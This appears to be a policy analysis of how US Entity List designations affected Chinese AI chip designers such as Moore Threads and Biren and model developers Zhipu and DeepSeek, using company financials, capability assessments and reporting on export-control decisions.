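Moore Threads' main AI product is now the MTT S5000, which it sells in large numbers for data centres in cities including Beijing, Wuxi and Hangzhou. In the first half of 2026, revenue rose by 147% to RMB1.736 billion, more than in the whole of 2025, and the net loss shrank by 96%, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). The company also plans a second share listing in Hong Kong and has agreed with JD Cloud, the cloud business of the retailer JD.com, to build a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

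Moore Threads reported revenue of RMB1.552 billion and net profit of RMB49 million in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was almost nineteen times that of a year earlier, but this multiple exaggerates the company's progress because it had sold only about RMB83 million of products in the same quarter of 2025. Shanghai Securities News' *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026) pointed out that, before its flotation, the company had expected to become profitable in 2027 at the earliest.

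The profit is also thin. Over the first nine months of 2026, operating costs slightly exceeded revenue, and the company needed subsidies, investment gains and similar items to report a profit of RMB38 million. Its gross margin fell from 62% to 54%. *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈* (Bu, 2026), the source for the margin figures, suggests supply costs, pricing and a different mix of products or customers as possible reasons, but the accounts do not show which mattered.

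Cash is the bigger concern, because operations used RMB3.3 billion in those nine months. Zheng (2026), in *摩尔线程第三季度扭亏，季度末存货超过前三季度营收*, calculated that inventory had grown by 152% since the end of 2025, to RMB3.36 billion, more than the company's revenue for the nine months. Moore Threads had also paid suppliers RMB2.6 billion in advance. It has attributed this kind of spending to larger production and strategic stockpiling. Stockpiling makes sense for a company that could lose another supplier, but some of the inventory could lose its value if customers choose a newer chip.

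Units of Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan were among the ten largest holders of its freely tradable shares in September 2026. Each held well under 1% of the company, but their holdings show that being on the Entity List does not stop American banks from owning a company's traded shares.

### Inspur's servers

Inspur assembles servers, so it needs processors rather than a foundry to make its own chip designs, and it has long relied on US companies such as Intel and Nvidia to supply them. In March 2025, two years after adding the parent company, BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries, including Inspur Electronic Information, the server maker whose shares trade in Shenzhen. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* described the wider aim of that round of listings as limiting China's ability to build the fastest supercomputers and hypersonic weapons, although the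 stated reason for listing the Inspur units concerned only military supercomputers.

The two listings make a useful comparison because the first did not name the server maker. The company's revenue fell from about RMB69.5 billion in 2022 to RMB65.9 billion in 2023, then rose to RMB114.8 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports. Net profit fell from RMB2.1 billion to RMB1.8 billion, then rose to RMB2.3 billion. A server maker could hardly have increased its revenue by 74% in a year without a large supply of processors, whether or not they came from Nvidia and AMD.

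The second listing should have hurt more, since it named the company that does the buying, carried footnote 4 and came with a policy of denial. Revenue still rose 90% in the first half of 2025, to about RMB80 billion. This is weak evidence that the company was unaffected, because the listing covered only half of the period and a server maker can keep shipping for months from parts it already holds.

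### Listed and unlisted designers in 2026

MetaX, a Shanghai GPU designer that appears to have stayed off the Entity List, is the closest comparison for Biren and Moore Threads. BIS listed Cambricon, the largest of the four companies below, in December 2022, so it can't serve as an unlisted comparison. The figures come from Yicai Global's *China's GPU Sector Advances in First Half* (2026) and, for Cambricon, Global Times.

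| First half of 2026 | On the Entity List | Revenue (RMB billion) | Growth | Net profit or loss (RMB million) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cambricon | Since December 2022 | 6.0 | 108% | +2,311 |
| Moore Threads | Since October 2023 | 1.7 | 147% | −12 |
| MetaX | Apparently not | 1.3 | 45% | +612 |
| Biren | Since October 2023 | 1.2 | 1,998% | −377 |

MetaX, the unlisted company, was not the largest and grew the most slowly. It was much more profitable than Biren, partly because Biren's research budget was about RMB280 million larger. MetaX's profit also looks unusual. The company expected higher third-quarter revenue than its second-quarter run rate would imply, yet forecast a result between a RMB25 million loss and a RMB105 million profit.

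Four companies are too few to settle whether a listing still severely handicaps a chip designer, especially as they differ in age, products and customers. But the state of the market in 2026 suggests that it does not. This may be because TSMC's 2024 decision pushed listed and unlisted companies towards the same Chinese foundries.

Those foundries are a shared bottleneck because US controls limit the chipmaking equipment they can buy, and they have to serve Huawei as well as the smaller designers. Memory is another bottleneck because AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory chips placed beside the processor), and the US restricts its sale to China. In January 2025 BIS also tightened controls on the ordinary memory technology used to make high-bandwidth memory, which chip experts expected to affect ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a leading Chinese producer.

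The companies' spending is consistent with scarce supply. Biren said it had secured ample capacity, but its advance payments for stock and services more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to RMB1.5 billion. Cambricon's prepayments quadrupled in nine months, to RMB3.0 billion. The companies would have less reason to pay so much up front if supply were plentiful, although rapid growth alone would require some prepayment.

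### Did US controls create the market?

In October 2023, the Chinese analyst Zhang Xiaorong predicted that demand would plunge for Biren and Moore Threads. Many observers now claim the opposite, that US controls created the demand for their chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth* tied Biren's rise to the second half of 2025, after Nvidia and other US companies stopped supplying AI GPUs to China because of export controls.

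Biren's sales fit that account well, rising from RMB59 million in the first half of 2025 to RMB976 million in the second. But Moore Threads' revenue fell sharply in the third quarter of 2025, just when the gap left by Nvidia should have helped it. Both companies were selling large clusters to a few customers, and Biren's five largest customers provided 90% of its 2024 revenue. A single delivery could therefore greatly change a quarter's revenue, which makes the timing of one company's growth poor evidence for that account on its own.

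The country-wide controls that began in October 2022 did little for Nvidia's small Chinese rivals while Nvidia could still sell weaker chips designed for China. Biren's revenue for 2023 and 2024 together was under RMB400 million. Two suppliers held 94% of the Chinese market in 2024, according to figures Biren gave investors. Even in 2025, Biren's share was below 3%.

Other factors contributed to the eventual surge in sales. Moore Threads credits growing demand for AI computing, which has raised chip sales outside China too. Beijing has also encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips and, from 2025, reportedly discouraged them from buying some of the Nvidia products that Washington still allowed. The controls probably explain much of Chinese buyers' preference for domestic chips, but much less of their overall demand for chips.

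None of this demand came from the Entity List. A designation restricts what Biren can buy but doesn't stop Nvidia from selling to Biren's customers. The country-wide controls removed Nvidia as a competitor, but the listings made it harder for Biren and Moore Threads to produce chips that could replace Nvidia's. This protection from competition is also easier to reverse than the listings. It will shrink if Washington licenses more Nvidia sales and Beijing lets Chinese companies buy the chips, but Biren and Moore Threads will remain on the list.

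## Zhipu, listed in 2025, and DeepSeek, still unlisted

Unlike Biren and Moore Threads, Zhipu and DeepSeek develop large language models, so they had no foundry access to lose. They need a lot of computing power but can rent much of it from companies that own the chips. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025. As of the latest reports, DeepSeek had not been added, although a US government panel approved its listing in 2025.

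### Zhipu's denial and its forecast

BIS explained the Zhipu listing in one sentence of its Federal Register notice. It accused ten Zhipu companies of advancing China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research", but cited no military customer, contract or project. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, replied that the decision had no factual basis and predicted that the listing would not substantially affect its business, because it had itself mastered the core technology of large models.

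Zhipu's fundraising fits that forecast. The company had raised about $410 million the month before it was added to the Entity List, and state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in roughly RMB1.8 billion more in March 2025. It floated in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, raising HK$4.35 billion at HK$116.20 a share. In July it raised another HK$31.4 billion by selling 19.78 million shares at HK$1,588 each, almost fourteen times the flotation price, according to its interim results for 2026. The July sale covered only about 4% of Zhipu's shares but raised more than twice as much as SenseTime's five placings combined.

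The July price valued Zhipu at roughly HK$740 billion, more than 300 times its annualized revenue for the first half of 2026. A valuation that high mostly reflects investors' hopes for Chinese AI, so it is poor evidence about the health of the business, but it does show that the Entity List designation did not keep investors away.

Zhipu's revenue rose by 400% to RMB954 million in the first half of 2026. Nearly all the growth came from selling online access to its models, which brought in RMB825 million, up from RMB29 million a year earlier. Sales of models that customers install on their own computers fell by a fifth.

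Zhipu lost RMB2.07 billion in the same six months and spent more than twice its revenue on research. The loss was smaller than a year earlier mainly because an accounting charge on early investors' shares had almost disappeared. Excluding that charge and share-based pay, the loss grew by 12%. Zhipu had RMB4.0 billion in cash at the end of June, enough to cover about a year's losses, so it needed new money. The July sale raised the equivalent of RMB27.2 billion.

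The Entity List does not restrict a company's sales or fundraising, so these figures are an easier test of Zhipu's forecast than the company's models and chips are.

### From GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.3

Zhipu released GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, in July 2025, six months after the listing. It then released six more main versions, ending with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Its models' scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 32 for GLM-4.6 to 60 for GLM-5.3.

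CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Zhipu released it in June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which the US developer Anthropic had released four months earlier. Another Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, later beat GLM-5.2 in CAISI's hacking tests.

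Zhipu considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, an American AI developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks without human help, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

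Some of this progress may have come from copying US models. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that Zhipu had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If Graphistry is right, Zhipu's results are weaker evidence of how well it can develop models without American technology. They would also show that export restrictions do little to stop a company from learning from a US model's answers.

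### Which chips trained the models, and which run them

Developers use chips to train a model and then to serve it, or run it for customers. Training a large model is usually harder to move to new chips than serving it, because thousands of processors have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and one fault can interrupt the whole job. A company serving a model can divide customers' requests among many smaller groups of chips.

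The clearest case of Zhipu training on domestic chips is GLM-Image, an image generator from January 2026. Zhipu and Huawei said they trained it entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. GLM-Image is much smaller than Zhipu's main language models, so it does not show that Zhipu could train those the same way.

In its launch statement for GLM-5 in February 2026, Zhipu presented domestic chips as a way to run the model, and named suppliers including Huawei, Moore Threads and Cambricon. GLM-5 is nevertheless often described online as a Huawei-trained model. iFlytek made a much stronger claim for Spark X1 than Zhipu did for GLM-5.

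Zhipu's evidence on serving models is better. It reported in its interim results that it runs models on more than 100,000 domestic chips and that GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model, was the first it had served at very large scale entirely on a domestic cluster. The main technical obstacle was the chips' limited memory, so Zhipu wrote software that does extra calculation to save memory and data transfer. This tripled performance on the same hardware. Zhipu says that for coding work, the cost per unit of text is now comparable with that of mainstream imported chips.

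Training and serving a model are also becoming more alike. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu attributes the improvement to a month of further training, much of it reinforcement learning on long tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts practice tasks and learns from the results. Generating those attempts is much like serving customers, so domestic chips could do much of the work even if a company still used Nvidia chips for the rest. However, Zhipu's claims about domestic chips concern inference, so their use in reinforcement learning remains a possibility.

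Zhipu has not had all the computing power it wanted. In January 2026 it limited daily sales of its coding subscription because it could not serve more customers. Its prepayments, mostly for computing services, rose from RMB116 million to RMB1.24 billion in the first half of the year. Zhipu blames "persistent global supply constraints on compute". The principal risks listed in its interim results include its dependence on outside computing providers, but not the Entity List.

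The shortage is weak evidence that the listing harmed Zhipu, because use of its models had grown more than fortyfold since the start of the year and unlisted developers were short of chips too. The listing does make it harder for Zhipu to buy the Nvidia chips that the US government licenses for sale to China, though renting chips has partly offset this.

### The accusations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model came close to the best American reasoning models at a much lower price. In an April 2025 report, the House Select Committee on China recommended tighter export controls. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, and other Republicans asked the Pentagon in December to add DeepSeek to its separate list of Chinese military companies, Reuters reported. Critics make three main accusations against DeepSeek, and the evidence for them varies.

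A senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington defence research institute, later examined several hundred tenders from the Chinese military's procurement network and found DeepSeek's models in use. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders (Taipei Times, 2025). Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so military use does not prove that the company helped. The official's claim is more damaging if true, but he published no evidence for it.

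The Select Committee's 2025 report said that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips "currently restricted from export" to China, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. Some of those chips may have been legal when DeepSeek bought them. DeepSeek said it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia could sell in China without a licence until October 2023. In February 2026, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a new model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington had never allowed Nvidia to sell in China.

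The third accusation is that DeepSeek trained its models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. The Select Committee considered it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had done this unlawfully to create R1, a finding that Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, repeated in testimony to Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had traced more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to a DeepSeek campaign. It attributed millions to each of two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, so distillation gives little reason to single out DeepSeek.

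In a 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages they used contained text written by AI models. This partly answers the accusation but doesn't address Anthropic's later claim.

### The listing that Commerce held back

In June 2026, Reuters reported that in 2025 the interagency committee in charge of the Entity List had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). DeepSeek was to be listed for its alleged support for China's military and intelligence services, according to Morales (2026) in *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*.

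BIS had not published the rule needed to carry out the vote. Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. Listings were pending for at least 75 Chinese companies working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Philip Luck of CSIS told Reuters that BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. The Russian state agency Sputnik relayed these details in *美國暫緩將DeepSeek及百餘家公司列入貿易黑名單* (2026).

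China's Foreign Ministry responded by accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing the Entity List. But Chinese experts welcomed the reported delay as a sign of steadier relations, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

Officials examined the evidence and found against DeepSeek, but the company stayed off the list because trade diplomacy took priority.

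Other parts of the government have taken narrower measures. On 19 October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The ban does not restrict what DeepSeek may buy.

BIS has also resumed at least some listings. On 24 November it added the Singapore-based Alibaba subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions and six companies linked to Megaspeed, a data-centre business also based in Singapore. Officials cited a risk that the companies would divert AI chips. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, seventeen months before the listing, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). All seven companies are in Southeast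 Asia, and BIS did not list Alibaba itself, so we can infer little from the decision about whether Commerce is now ready to list DeepSeek.

### What listing DeepSeek would change

The country-wide chip controls, including the November 2026 rule on rented computing, already apply to DeepSeek. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that were renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies before that rule have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or risk future export restrictions.

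Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would still largely cut off its access to Nvidia's powerful H200 chip and to ordinary American servers. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Beijing had conditionally approved DeepSeek's purchase of the H200, which Washington had begun to license for China.

Listing would also make it harder for DeepSeek to get technical help. Moolenaar said in January 2026 that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently on H800 chips. Engineers need a licence to share unpublished technology covered by the EAR with a listed company. This seems to me a stronger argument for listing DeepSeek than the general claim that it uses too many American chips, because existing controls do not clearly prevent that kind of help.

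Supporters can also argue that listing DeepSeek would be consistent with listing Zhipu. BIS listed Zhipu because it believed the company's AI research was helping the Chinese military, and officials now make a similar accusation against DeepSeek and have published more detail to support it.

The main argument against listing DeepSeek is that the additional restrictions may achieve too little to justify the diplomatic damage. China could bring back the export controls it suspended under the trade truce. Listing might also push DeepSeek towards Huawei's chips, as it did with iFlytek. If the accusation about Blackwell chips is correct, DeepSeek has already found ways around a licence requirement, and another one would help only if enforcement improved.

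A listing would have almost no effect on the DeepSeek models that people have already downloaded. It would restrict exports to DeepSeek, but an American company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers sends nothing to China. Seventeen months after Zhipu was listed, for example, the American company Graphistry was recommending Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for cybersecurity work.

Congress has begun to treat American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models as a separate problem. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on it after a seven-month investigation. They obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees warned that users can adapt and rename a downloaded model until its origin is hard to trace. They also described a series of breaches at South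 Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker's software ran on a DeepSeek model.

In their report, the committees used Zhipu's latest model as an example of a dangerous capability that anyone can download, and added a short annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Their twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and requiring an inventory of a product's AI components, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Such measures would affect the use of Chinese models in the United States much more directly than an Entity List designation does.

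### Zhipu and DeepSeek compared

According to CAISI's assessment, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably ahead of every open-weight model available in June 2026, including DeepSeek's. If listing severely damaged a model developer, we might expect Zhipu to have fallen behind DeepSeek instead.

The two companies' use of chips does not show a clear effect of listing either. Zhipu serves models on domestic chips at large scale, but so far the only model it has publicly said it trained on them is a smaller image model. DeepSeek has had similar difficulties while unlisted. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that it had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's chips, run into repeated technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's for training, though it still wanted to use Huawei's for inference. Beijing had encouraged DeepSeek to try Huawei's chips, so an unlisted company can face the same pressure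 to switch to domestic ones.

Funding is harder to compare because DeepSeek does not publish accounts and built its early models with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Zhipu depended on outside investors from the start, so it had more to lose if its Entity List designation deterred them.

Even a clear difference between the two companies would be weak evidence of the listing's effect. Zhipu might have produced better models had it not been listed. DeepSeek has faced the threat of listing since early 2025, which may have made its suppliers cautious. If DeepSeek also obtained banned chips, as US officials allege, its results do not show what an unlisted company can achieve legally.

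MiniMax is a better comparison on funding. It also develops language models, was not on the Entity List, and went public in Hong Kong the day after Zhipu. It raised about HK$4.8 billion, slightly more than Zhipu, and its shares doubled on their first day, while Zhipu's rose 13%. Investors may have valued Zhipu less because it was on the Entity List, but they also had commercial reasons to prefer MiniMax. MiniMax earned most of its revenue abroad from consumer apps, while Zhipu still relied mainly on installing models for Chinese organisations, a business that shrank in the following six months.
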